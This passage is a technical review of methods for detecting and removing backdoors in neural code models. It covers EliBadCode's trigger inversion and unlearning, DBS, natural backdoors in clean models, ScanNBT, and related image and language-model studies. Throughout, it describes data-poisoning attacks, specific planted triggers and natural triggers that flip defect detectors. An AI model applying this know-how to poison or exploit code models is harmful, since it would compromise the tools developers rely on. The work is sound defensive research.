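MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their own median. A value below the median with an index above 2 counts as an outlier. Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the sizes of the triggers they recovered. Their six backdoored image models, which had between 10 and 2,622 labels, all had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

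Defect detection and clone detection have only two labels, so the rule cannot flag either label. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.02 for "not defective" and 1.20 for "defective". The median is 0.61, and both losses are 0.59 away from it, so the MAD is also 0.59 and both labels have an index of 0.67. Any two different losses give the same index.

Sun and colleagues must have used some other rule for these tasks, but they do not describe it. They may have picked the label with the lower loss. This can identify the more likely target in a model known to have a backdoor, but it cannot show whether a model has one, since a clean model can also be easier to push toward one label than the other. When Chen and colleagues later ran EliBadCode's search on a clean CodeBERT defect detector, the best string it found had a success rate of 57% toward "not defective" and 18% toward "defective".

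DBS avoids the problem by flagging a model if its lowest loss is below a fixed threshold. But Shen and colleagues set the threshold using a quarter of the TrojAI training models, and they already knew which of those were clean and which were backdoored. A defender with one downloaded model would have to train a similar collection first.

### The test on 24 models

Sun and colleagues report that EliBadCode can distinguish clean from backdoored models. They tested it on 24 models, six of which were clean. EliBadCode wrongly flagged none of the six, while DBS flagged three, a false positive rate of 50%. With so few clean models, a method with a 25% false positive rate would still have an 18% chance of flagging none.

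The study reports that EliBadCode could tell backdoored models from clean ones, but not how many of the 18 backdoored models it detected. The test appears to have covered defect and clone detection but not code search, since two tasks and three model architectures would make six clean models, and three attacks on each would make 18 backdoored ones.

Some clean models may also be harder to recognize than these six were. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the search found a string with a 73.82% success rate on a clean UniXcoder defect detector. This is well below the nearly 100% that attackers achieve with planted triggers, but a threshold for flagging models has to fall between the two rates.

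### Dropping tokens that contribute nothing

The search always returns five tokens, even if the real trigger is shorter. *Neural Cleanse* shrinks an image trigger during the search by penalizing its size, but there is no simple way to do this with the number of tokens. EliBadCode therefore removes the unnecessary tokens afterwards, in a step called anchoring.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (2024), an earlier version of the EliBadCode study, gives an example in which the search returned `Test`, `o`, `Info`, `Create` and `Float`. Only `Test` and `o` helped activate the backdoor. The other three are common in ordinary code, so a model trained to ignore the whole string might do worse on functions that contain them.

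Anchoring tests each token in turn, keeping it only if deleting it changes the inversion loss by more than 0.15. If the loss is 0.02 with all five tokens, 0.05 without `Info` and 1.50 without `Test`, EliBadCode discards `Info` and keeps `Test`. Sun and colleagues chose the threshold by examining backdoored models whose triggers they knew, where deleting useful tokens changed the loss much more than deleting the others.

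The rule could fail if a backdoor responds to several interchangeable tokens, as in the version of BadCode that uses one of five. If the search returned two of these tokens, deleting either one would leave the other to activate the backdoor, so the loss would barely change and anchoring would discard both. The EliBadCode experiments used only the version of BadCode with one fixed token.

### What each step contributes

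Sun and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to measure the effect of each, using a CodeBERT defect detector backdoored with CodePoisoner's `testo_init`. The table gives the number of rounds (which they call epochs) needed to find a trigger, and the results after they trained the model to ignore what the search had found. The last column, from the 2024 version, counts the single-character edits needed to turn the recovered trigger into the real one.

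| Version | Rounds | ASR | Accuracy | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25 | 0.24% | 62.57% | 6 |
| No vocabulary filter | Not found | 100% | 63.73% | 9 |
| No choice of position | 52 | 0.24% | 62.57% | 6 |
| No anchoring | 25 | 0.08% | 60.98% | 15 |

Without the vocabulary filter, the search never found a usable trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. This is a large effect for a filter that removes only about two thirds of the tokens. One likely reason is that, without the filter, tokens that could never appear in a name take up places in the shortlists of 64.

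Choosing the least sensitive position halved the length of the search. Every other figure is identical with and without this step, so both searches probably found the same trigger. In a separate test, however, the search found no working trigger at some of the more sensitive positions, even after 100 rounds. The exact reduction in search length is uncertain because the search starts from random tokens and the comparison appears to rest on a single run of each version.

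Anchoring protected the model's normal performance. Without it, the ASR was slightly lower, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. On test functions that contained the unnecessary tokens, accuracy was 54.92%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels.

All these results come from one model and one attack, so they do not show whether the steps matter as much for CodeT5, for clone detection, or for AFRAIDOOR, whose triggers vary from sample to sample.

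### How close the recovered trigger is

The real trigger, `testo_init`, has ten characters, so a recovered trigger six edits away is only a partial match. In the example from the 2024 version, the two useful tokens join to make `Testo`, which is six edits from `testo_init` (one change of case and five added characters). The search seems to have found the first half of the trigger, and that was enough to activate the backdoor.

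On clone detection, EliBadCode's trigger was five edits from the real one. The triggers from DBS were much further away:

| Method | Defect detection: edits | Defect detection: BLEU | Clone detection: edits | Clone detection: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 19 | 9.27 | 14 | 8.20 |
| EliBadCode without anchoring | 16 | 19.62 | 14 | 23.30 |
| EliBadCode | 6 | 29.56 | 5 | 36.79 |

Even without anchoring, the step that deletes unnecessary tokens, EliBadCode's reconstructed triggers scored higher than DBS's on BLEU against the real trigger. But most of EliBadCode's advantage in edit distance comes from anchoring. Without it, the two methods' triggers had the same edit distance from the real one on clone detection.

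DBS's settings also put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* used DBS with its original parameters, which Shen and colleagues had set to search for ten tokens. A longer string needs more deletions to match a short trigger, whatever else it contains. Sun and colleagues also gave DBS their reduced vocabulary, but it still did not work well. They think a smaller vocabulary creates more places for the search to get stuck.

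A recovered trigger can be useful even if it looks different from the real one. In two of the face recognition models that Wang and colleagues tested, the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image and at least six times smaller than the attacker's, but it still fooled the models more than 97.5% of the time. In the experiments that removed one step at a time, the number of edits between the recovered string and the real trigger was also a poor guide to usefulness. The string found without anchoring was 15 edits away and reduced the ASR to almost zero, while the one found without the vocabulary filter was nine edits away and did not help to remove the backdoor.

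### Recovering the target word in code search

In code search, the attacker's target is a word in the query, such as "file", instead of a label. A defender who knew the word could search for the trigger with the loss that Chen and colleagues give for code search:

L(t) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − f(qᵢ, sᵢ ⊕ t))²

Here qᵢ is a query containing the word, and f is the model's score for how well the query matches the snippet. A perfect match scores 1, so the loss falls as the candidate trigger raises the scores.

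In practice, the defender has to find the target word as well as the trigger. DBS runs a separate search for each possible target, which is easy with two labels but impractical with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, especially since a word can consist of several tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore did not test DBS on code search.

EliBadCode searches for the query word and the code trigger at the same time. It inserts a random word into the queries and a random trigger into the code, then uses gradients to improve both, aiming to bring the altered queries and snippets as close together as possible. Sun and colleagues used 30 clean pairs of queries and snippets for the search.

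Some words and identifiers naturally belong together, so a good match does not prove that the search has found a backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that, in a clean model, renaming a variable to `filename` moved a snippet from sixth to second place for a query about reading from a file. With classification, the defender can at least compare the losses for different labels, but a joint search returns one pair, and the study does not explain how to decide whether that pair is suspicious.

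The paper also compares recovered and real triggers only for defect and clone detection, so it does not show whether the joint search found the word "file". Triggered snippets ranked lower after the researchers trained the model to ignore what the search found, but this is only indirect evidence that the search worked.

Code repair and code generation would be harder still, because the attacker's target can be any piece of code. Sun and colleagues did not test EliBadCode on either task.

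## Making a model unlearn a reconstructed trigger

After EliBadCode finds a likely trigger and target label, it trains the model a little more to break the link between them. Researchers call this unlearning.

### The unlearning objective

Data poisoning trains a model to do two things: to give clean samples their correct labels, and to give triggered samples the attacker's label. Sun and colleagues keep the first goal and reverse the second. Their objective is to minimize

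E[ ℓ(f(s), y) ] − E[ ℓ(f(s ⊕ t), y\*) ]

where E means the average over the samples, s is a clean sample with correct label y, t is the recovered trigger, y\* is the suspected target label and ℓ is the cross-entropy.

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary code. The minus sign makes the total fall as the model becomes less likely to give triggered code the target label. For example, if training lowers the probability of the target label from 99% to 1%, the loss for that label rises from 0.01 to 4.6. The technique is called gradient ascent because training raises this loss instead of lowering it.

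The subtracted loss has no upper limit, so the total loss keeps falling even after the trigger has stopped helping the attacker. Only the clean samples and the length of training limit how far it falls.

EliBadCode uses clean data equal to 10% of the original training set and puts the recovered trigger into 20% of it, the same proportions Wang and colleagues had used for image models. When Sun and colleagues put the trigger into too many samples, accuracy on normal code fell.

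They also update only the model's last layer, which usually turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a label. Training every layer on so little data can make a model forget its normal task. In their defect detection test, changing only the last layer removed the backdoor without a large drop in accuracy. With CodeT5, unlearning took about one minute on defect detection, eight on clone detection and 30 on code search.

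### Which label the triggered samples get

Sun and colleagues describe the training data in two incompatible ways. In the method section, the triggered samples have the "inverted label", the target label that the search found. In the experimental settings section, the same samples have their correct labels.

Ordinary training on triggered samples with the target label would strengthen the backdoor, but the target label is correct when the loss on those samples is subtracted. The 2024 version of *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* supports this reading, because the subtracted term in its objective contains the inverted label. The other description matches Wang and colleagues' method, which leaves the labels unchanged and uses the ordinary loss.

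When a faulty function contains the trigger, training with correct labels and training with the unlearning objective both push the model towards "defective", since a detector with two labels can only make "not defective" less likely by making "defective" more likely. When a sound function contains the trigger, correct labels teach the model that the function is still sound, while the objective pushes the model to call it defective. Training with correct labels on both kinds of function therefore teaches the model to ignore the trigger, but the objective can teach it to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect.

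The number of triggered samples is also confusing. A tenth of the Devign training set is about 2,185 functions, and 20% of that is 437, but Sun and colleagues report about 218, half as many. That would make sense if they put the trigger only into functions from one class, presumably the defective ones. In that case, correct labels would also teach the model to associate the trigger with defects.

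The results rule out ordinary training on the target label, because that would have left the attack working. They do not show which of the other procedures the team used, but the team's published code might.

### Results on 27 models

Sun and colleagues tested three attacks on three tasks and three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder), with 2% of the training data poisoned. As a control, they took the models poisoned by two of the attacks and fine-tuned them on the same amount of clean data with the same settings, but without the recovered trigger. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from the individual results. For code search, a higher ANR is better.

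| Task and attack | Measure | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodePoisoner | ASR | 99.0% | 94.6% | 0.9% |
| Defect detection, BadCode | ASR | 99.8% | 96.8% | 2.6% |
| Defect detection, AFRAIDOOR | ASR | 95.9% | Not tested | 10.3% |
| Clone detection, CodePoisoner | ASR | 100% | 97.0% | 4.7% |
| Clone detection, BadCode | ASR | 100% | 97.1% | 6.1% |
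| Clone detection, AFRAIDOOR | ASR | 94.4% | Not tested | 15.1% |
| Code search, CodePoisoner | ANR | 9.6% | 15.5% | 25.0% |
| Code search, BadCode | ANR | 10.0% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| Code search, AFRAIDOOR | ANR | 10.2% | Not tested | 25.0% |

The recovered trigger matters because fine-tuning on clean code alone does not remove the backdoor. In the control, ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR above 92% for every model on the two detection tasks.

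Whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor may depend on how the attacker planted it. Wang and colleagues ran the same control on image models. Fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate above 93% in all four models backdoored by data poisoning, but lowered it to 11% and 0% in two models whose attacker had retuned particular neurons. All the code models in Sun and colleagues' test were backdoored by data poisoning, which appears to be harder to undo with ordinary fine-tuning.

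AFRAIDOOR was the hardest of the three attacks to remove. On clone detection, its ASR stayed between 14% and 16%, compared with 1.6% for a clean CodeBERT, probably because AFRAIDOOR's triggers vary from sample to sample and a single recovered string represents only some of them.

Unlearning only partly repaired code search. The attack moved malicious snippets from about halfway down the results list to around the 10% mark, and unlearning moved them back to about 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning also achieved more than a third of this improvement. KillBadCode had fully restored the ANR in its own test, although with less poison in the data.

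Unlearning also depends on the quality of the recovered trigger. When Sun and colleagues used triggers found by DBS, the ASR for CodePoisoner stayed at 98% or more on both defect detection and clone detection. Results were better against BadCode, whose trigger is the single token `rb`, but the average ASR was still 46% on defect detection and 64% on clone detection.

The repair reduced accuracy only slightly. Sun and colleagues state that the accuracy of BadCode models on defect detection fell by 0.01%, but their individual results show an average fall from 63.8% to 62.6%. They may have meant 0.01 as a fraction, which is one percentage point. On clone detection, the F1 score rose by two to three points, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it just as much, so the extra training explains the gain.

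The same treatment lowered the defect detection accuracy of clean models by at most one point. A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor could therefore apply the treatment anyway.

### When the success rate is too low

On defect detection, some ASRs were lower than a clean model's. CodeBERT's ASR for CodePoisoner fell to 0.24%, compared with 46% for a clean CodeBERT on CodePoisoner's renaming in the KillBadCode tests.

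The counting rule may explain this. Sun and colleagues say they follow Li and colleagues, who leave out inputs the model already got wrong, but the formula Sun and colleagues print divides by all samples outside the target class. If they used that formula, the repaired model must label almost every faulty function "defective" once it contains the trigger, including the many it would otherwise miss, so the trigger would still control the answer by pushing it toward "defective" instead of away from it.

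Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, call this effect trigger shifting and show how gradient ascent can cause it. A classifier gives each label k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. The gradient of the loss for the target label is

∂ℓ/∂z\* = p\* − 1 for the target's own score

∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other label's score

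The first is negative and the second positive, so raising the loss lowers the target's score and raises all the others. This step does not make the model return to the answer it would give without the trigger.

Their alternative, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For each clean sample, it makes a copy containing the trigger and compares the two. Let p and q be the predicted probabilities for the clean sample and the copy, h and hₜ the model's internal representations of them, and θ and θ₀ the model's parameters now and before unlearning. The loss is

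L = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 L_rep + 0.05 L_reg

L_pred = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

L_rep = 1 − cos(h, hₜ)

L_reg = ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean samples. L_pred measures the difference between the two predictions using Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, and is zero when they match. L_rep measures the difference between the representations, and L_reg keeps the model close to its starting point.

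Suppose a model gives a movie review a 70% probability of being negative, but only 1% when the trigger is added. Gradient ascent raises the probability for the triggered review and can push it well past 70%, whereas L_pred in TICU is lowest when the two probabilities are equal.

Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on text, not code. They combined three datasets (movie reviews, hate speech and news topics), five models ranging from DistilBERT to language models with seven billion parameters, and three kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure), which made 45 settings. In each setting, they compared TICU with the best of several earlier unlearning methods.

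Their main measure is accuracy on a test set in which every sample contains the trigger but keeps its correct label. They compare this with the accuracy of a model retrained on clean data. A model with a shifted trigger would score badly on this test even if its ASR were zero. TICU came closer to the retrained model in 30 of the 45 settings. With Llama-2 on movie reviews, for example, it was within 0.4 points for the sentence-structure trigger, while the best earlier method was 12 points away.

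TICU was less successful at stopping the original attack. According to the published figures, it beat the best earlier method in only 17 of the 45 settings, measured by how many samples flipped to the attacker's label. After TICU, the sentence-structure trigger still made Mistral assign 69% of news articles to the attacker's topic.

The method seems suited to code, because renaming a variable or adding dead code does not change what a program does, so the right answer should stay the same. But Chapagain and colleagues estimated each trigger from suspected poisoned samples in the training data. They did not test the method with reconstructed triggers, which someone who has only the finished model would need to use. Their measure would be easy to apply to EliBadCode. Inserting the trigger into both sound and faulty functions would show whether the repaired detectors ignore it or have learned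 to treat it as a defect.

### Whether other triggers still work

Sun and colleagues measured success with the triggers they had planted. A real defender can test only with the reconstructed trigger, which can make a repair look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues tried to repair one face recognition model by disabling 30% of the neurons in its second-to-last layer. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Unlearning on the same model lowered the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

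A model may also respond to patterns that neither the attacker nor the defender has used. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in image classifiers. They planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using three datasets of small images. They then repaired the models and searched for a slight change to each image that would produce the attacker's label. The search favored changes that affected the model's internal features in the same way as the original trigger.

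One repair was unlearning with the attacker's actual trigger, the best a defender could hope to reconstruct. The researchers trained the model for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger and the correct label. For three of the four attacks, the original trigger then worked only about as often as chance would predict. The alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

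On a dataset with ten classes, two other repair methods worked much better against the original triggers than against alternative ones. After BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers had an ASR of 9% to 21% and the alternative ones 74% to 87%. After NAD, which uses a clean model as a teacher, the ranges were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85%.

These patterns might not use the backdoor, since adversarial examples can also fool unpoisoned image classifiers. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do nothing to clean models, but they do not report how often their search for alternative triggers succeeds on clean models. Their formal definition of the "backdoor region" covers every set of features that the model assigns to the target label, so a clean model has such a region too.

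The alternative triggers also differ from image to image. An ordinary backdoor is dangerous largely because one pattern works on almost any input without further computation. Abad and colleagues say that finding a single alternative trigger that works on many images would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave that search to future work.

Code models repaired by EliBadCode may have similar problems. EliBadCode changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers still respond to the trigger as they did before. If someone later replaced or retrained the last layer, the model might learn to use that response again.

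But changing the last layer could also stop more than one trigger. Suppose the layer computes the target label's score as w · h, where h is the list of features and w a list of weights. If the trigger shifts the features by d, the score becomes

w · (h + d) = w · h + w · d

Unlearning changes w so that w · d no longer favors the attacker. Any other pattern that shifts the features by the same d then stops working too. Only patterns that reach the target label by shifting the features differently would still work. Abad and colleagues suspect that w still depends heavily on the direction of d after unlearning, but they retrained whole networks, so their result does not show what happens when only the last layer changes.

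Code also gives an attacker less freedom than an image, because a program must still compile after it is changed, whereas every pixel can be altered slightly. Still, EliBadCode's search can find strings that often fool even clean code models, so a repaired model would probably have similar weaknesses. Sun and colleagues do not report running the search again on the repaired model and comparing the result with that for a clean model, which would be a useful test.

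Repeating the search and unlearning can help when an attacker has planted several triggers. Wang and colleagues put nine into a traffic sign classifier, all with the same target label. One round removed only one trigger, but three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

Unlearning one backdoor sometimes removes others without further search. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) studied this in six general language models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Their effects included switching to French or German, writing in capitals and producing a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation.

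In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect. To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part of the network, then added up the differences between each pair of removals. The smaller the total, the more likely one removal was to suppress the other backdoor. The rank correlation between this total and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models.

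All the triggers had the same form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. Code triggers such as a renamed variable and a dead-code statement have much less in common. The fixed-sentence backdoors were also an exception, because removing other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time. Attacks on code repair most resemble this case, because the attacker wants the model to write one particular malicious function.

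## Trigger-like weaknesses in models nobody has poisoned

A search for triggers can also find one in a model that nobody has attacked. Training on clean data can leave a model with a natural backdoor, a weakness to some fixed pattern that changes its answers much as a planted trigger would.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models, most of them for images or text, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. For example, adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a classifier's verdict on 90% of them. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) found natural backdoors in models that analyze compiled programs, and could exploit them in two closed-source commercial tools.

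### Searching clean code models

Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in unpoisoned code models by using EliBadCode's search to find five-token names that would change the output. They tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder fine-tuned for four tasks. They also tested StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B as released, but only on code summarization.

The search had 12 targets. In defect detection, it tried to push the model toward each of the two labels. In code search, it tried to raise snippets in the results for queries containing "file" or "data". In summarization, it tried to replace a word in the summary with its opposite ("open" and "close", "read" and "write"), and in repair it did the same with `true` and `false` or `==` and `!=`. The three smaller models faced all 12 targets and the two larger ones faced the four for summarization, which makes 44 scenarios. These are the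 averages for each task, calculated from the individual results:

| Task | Measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder-1B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | ASR | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Code search | ANR | 27.2% | 28.1% | 26.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Summarization | ASR | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Code repair | ASR | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

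Planted triggers are much stronger than natural ones. In the same study, their ASR was close to 100% on defect detection, and in Sun and colleagues' tests they moved snippets to around the 10% mark in code search rankings. Natural triggers came close to that strength only in UniXcoder's defect detector.

Some of the effect on defect detection may come from the model's general sensitivity to names. Chen and colleagues count only the predictions that a trigger changed, so the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the attack success rate (ASR). But almost any new name will change some low-confidence predictions, and the study gives no figures for random names on this task.

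The results for summarization and code search may not show a weakness, because names are legitimate evidence in both tasks. The CodeBERT trigger for changing "write" to "read" was `portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ`, and the one for changing "open" to "close" was `company_sell_close_Compare_Close`. A model that is given a name containing "read" three times and describes the function as reading something has not clearly malfunctioned. Tao and colleagues' definition requires that a person would still put the altered input in its original class, and a programmer might not, because programmers rely on names too.

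Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a natural backdoor and a useful feature is not always clear. In their view, the risk comes from relying on a feature far more than the rest of the code justifies. They do not count a feature as a natural backdoor just because it predicts the answer well. For example, a defect detector has good reason to respond to `strcpy`, a C function that can cause memory errors.

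Defect detection gives the clearest examples, because a variable's name should not affect whether the code is faulty. Replacing a single name in one faulty C function with `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT classify the function as sound.

### Transfer between models

A trigger found in one model sometimes works in another. In one test, Chen and colleagues searched two of the three smaller models together and tried the resulting triggers on the third, which they had fine-tuned on the same dataset. In another, they took triggers from models fine-tuned on Python and tried them on models with the same architecture fine-tuned on Java. The triggers worked in both tests but were usually weaker than in the original models. They weakened less when the models shared a dataset than when the models shared only an architecture.

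The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, whose internals they could not inspect. They trained a model with 350 million parameters to imitate GPT-3.5's summaries of Java methods, then searched the small model for triggers. Three of the four searches found a trigger that worked on the small model. On GPT-3.5, one of these triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12% and the other two failed.

The successful trigger was meant to change "open" to "close". If it contained the word "close", as CodeBERT's trigger did, GPT-3.5 may have responded to the word's ordinary meaning. One weak success in four attempts is little evidence that natural backdoors spread easily to large commercial models.

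### Training data and training settings

Chen and colleagues suspected that natural backdoors come from uneven associations in the training data. For each code token, they calculated the share of its occurrences that came with the target output. They called a token biased if this share was more than three standard deviations above the average for all tokens.

All six CodeBERT triggers analyzed, two for code search and four for summarization, contained at least one biased token. In `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, the trigger for "file", the biased token was `filename`, at 6.5 standard deviations. Removing it weakened the trigger, raising the ANR from 31% to 41%, while removing unbiased tokens generally had little effect.

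Biased tokens do not fully explain these weaknesses. In code search, the five most biased tokens worked only slightly better as triggers than random tokens, so the combination of tokens seems to matter too. "Bias" may also be the wrong word for some of these associations, since code with a variable called `filename` usually does handle files.

To test the role of training settings, the researchers retrained a CodeBERT defect detector several times, changing seven settings one at a time, including the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. The attack success rate of the original triggers stayed at around 40%, so they concluded that these settings matter little.

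The two experiments used different tasks, which makes it harder to attribute natural backdoors in general to the training data. The analysis of biased tokens did not cover defect detection, where the data seems a less likely cause. Of the five tokens in `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, `Choice` never occurs in Devign, `Token` occurs in two of its 27,318 samples, and `Operation` occurs in seven. A model can hardly have learned a strong link between these three tokens and a label from so few examples.

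The weakness could instead come from CodeBERT's pre-training. All the retrained detectors started from the same pre-trained model, so they would all have inherited the weakness. Tao and colleagues also identified dataset composition as the main cause in the models they studied, but found that architecture and the learning procedure contributed too.

### Testing the defenses on natural backdoors

Chen and colleagues then tested five defenses against the triggers they had found. The table gives averages over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The unlearning figures are the published averages, and the others are calculated from the individual results. For code search, a higher ANR is better.

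| Task | Measure | No defense | Activation clustering | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | ASR | 37.4% | 21.4% | 36.8% | 42.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Code search | ANR | 27.3% | 32.4% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 48.7% |
| Summarization | ASR | 9.1% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Code repair | ASR | 3.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

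The undefended average for summarization is 9.1% here but 7.6% in the first experiment, although the triggers should be the same.

Some defenses made the models more vulnerable. For CodeBERT on defect detection, the ASR rose from 37.7% to 43.6% with KillBadCode and 47.1% with DeCE. Part of the increase may be ordinary variation, since retraining without any defense also produced an ASR of around 40%. In code search, every defense improved the ANR of every model, but only unlearning brought it close to 50%.

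Unsurprisingly, defenses that act before or during training did poorly. Filters are designed to delete poisoned samples, and clean data has none. KillBadCode looks for tokens that make code less predictable, but a common name such as `filename` may not have that effect. DeCE gives less weight to training examples to which the model assigns low probability, which would not remove an association found in much of the data.

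Activation clustering also works only if triggered samples form a separate group in the model's representations. Chen and colleagues compared a backdoored CodeBERT with a clean one, using 1,000 code snippets. The planted trigger shifted the last layer's representation by an average distance of 7.82, and the triggered samples formed a separate group. Natural triggers shifted it by 2.82, and the samples stayed mixed with ordinary code.

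CodePurify looks for the part of an input that most affects the model's answer, so it does not need poisoned training data. That part can be a natural trigger as well as a planted one. This may explain why CodePurify did best after unlearning on defect detection and summarization, but it still left an attack success rate of 29.1% on UniXcoder's defect detector.

### Why the comparison favors unlearning

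The unlearning method trained the models to ignore triggers that EliBadCode's search had found. Chen and colleagues then tested all the defenses with triggers from the same search, so unlearning had an advantage over the others.

They acknowledge this problem but argue that it does not explain the result. They point out that natural backdoors come from the training data rather than from EliBadCode, that unlearning also beat defenses that don't use trigger search, and that other versions of the search find effective triggers too. None of these points shows that an unlearned model resists triggers it was not trained on. The last makes the concern more serious, because it means there are other triggers to find.

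Chen and colleagues also say that an attacker who found a trigger the search had missed could still exploit the repaired model with nearly the original success rate. The comparison therefore supports the narrower conclusion that unlearning can remove natural triggers the defender has already found.

Even those results were mixed. On defect detection, unlearning lowered CodeT5's ASR only from 6.4% to 5.7%, while KillBadCode lowered it to 4.3%. Unlearning also reduced performance most in code search. UniXcoder's mean reciprocal rank (higher when the right snippet appears nearer the top) fell from 82.6 to 78.0 out of 100.

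### ScanNBT

Since unlearning depends on which triggers the search finds, Chen and colleagues developed ScanNBT to find a wider range of them. EliBadCode keeps refining one trigger, so most of the strings it finds are close variants of each other. When the success rate hasn't improved for ten rounds, ScanNBT stores the best trigger so far, excludes that trigger's tokens and restarts from new random ones.

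The researchers measured variety with Distinct-1, the number of different tokens divided by the total number of tokens in all the triggers. For example, two five-token triggers that share four tokens have six different tokens out of ten, for a score of 0.6. Distinct-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring tokens. For triggers that push CodeBERT toward the label "not defective", Distinct-1 rose from 0.21 with EliBadCode to 0.93 with ScanNBT, and Distinct-2 rose from 0.41 to 1.

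Much of this gain follows from the design. ScanNBT cannot reuse tokens from a stored trigger, while the EliBadCode results include every string from the search that came within ten percentage points of the best one. It is more informative that the new triggers worked about as well even though they had to use different tokens:

| Task | Measure | EliBadCode | ScanNBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Average ASR | 20.86% | 22.03% |
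| Code search | Average ANR | 36.00% | 33.21% |
| Summarization | Average ASR | 6.84% | 7.39% |

A lower ANR means a stronger trigger. These figures suggest that blocking one natural trigger leaves others of similar strength.

The extra variety takes little additional time. ScanNBT took 13 to 33 minutes per target for defect detection and code search, compared with 13 to 30 for EliBadCode. Both methods took between five and six hours on code repair. ScanNBT can run several searches in about the same time because EliBadCode spends much of its time on a trigger that has stopped improving. A version of ScanNBT that stopped the first time its search stalled took less than four minutes on defect detection, and its triggers were about as strong as EliBadCode's.

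Chen and colleagues tested ScanNBT only on CodeBERT. They do not report whether a model resists ScanNBT's triggers after unlearning EliBadCode's, which would be the most direct test of whether unlearning protects against triggers the defender has missed.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

If clean models contain working triggers, finding one does not prove that someone planted it. Sun and colleagues report that EliBadCode flagged none of six clean models as backdoored. Those models could still contain triggers if EliBadCode finds them but correctly classifies them as too weak to have been planted.

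However, it is unclear how EliBadCode makes that judgment, because the outlier rule that Sun and colleagues cite cannot work with only two labels. Without knowing which rule they used instead, we cannot tell how EliBadCode would treat a clean model with a strong natural trigger.

A trigger's strength helps indicate whether it was planted, since planted triggers are usually stronger. But a defender measures the string that the search recovers, which may be weaker than the attacker's original. The search's results can also vary considerably between runs. In the first experiment, it found a CodeBERT trigger for the target "not defective" with an ASR of 57%. In the ScanNBT comparison, EliBadCode's triggers for the same target averaged 32%, and all were within ten points of the best, so the best reached at most about 42%.

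For image classifiers, *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) proposes another way to tell planted triggers from natural ones, based on symmetry. The test compares the trigger sizes needed to change each of two classes into the other. These should be similar for a natural trigger, which usually works because the classes resemble each other, whereas a planted trigger makes the change easy in only one direction.

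Clean defect detectors do not always show this symmetry. UniXcoder's best triggers had attack success rates of 62% toward "defective" and 74% toward "not defective", which fits the pattern. But the rates were 18% and 57% for CodeBERT, and 3% and 10% for CodeT5. A symmetry test could therefore misclassify the natural triggers in CodeBERT and CodeT5 as planted, though the comparison is loose because these figures are success rates rather than trigger sizes.

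*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and Ma, 2021) compares the trigger's features with the smallest set of features that separates the two classes, and treats the trigger as planted only if the two sets differ. A similar test might correctly identify `filename` as a natural trigger in code search, since the name is ordinary evidence that code handles files. A meaningless name that fools a clean defect detector would be harder to classify.

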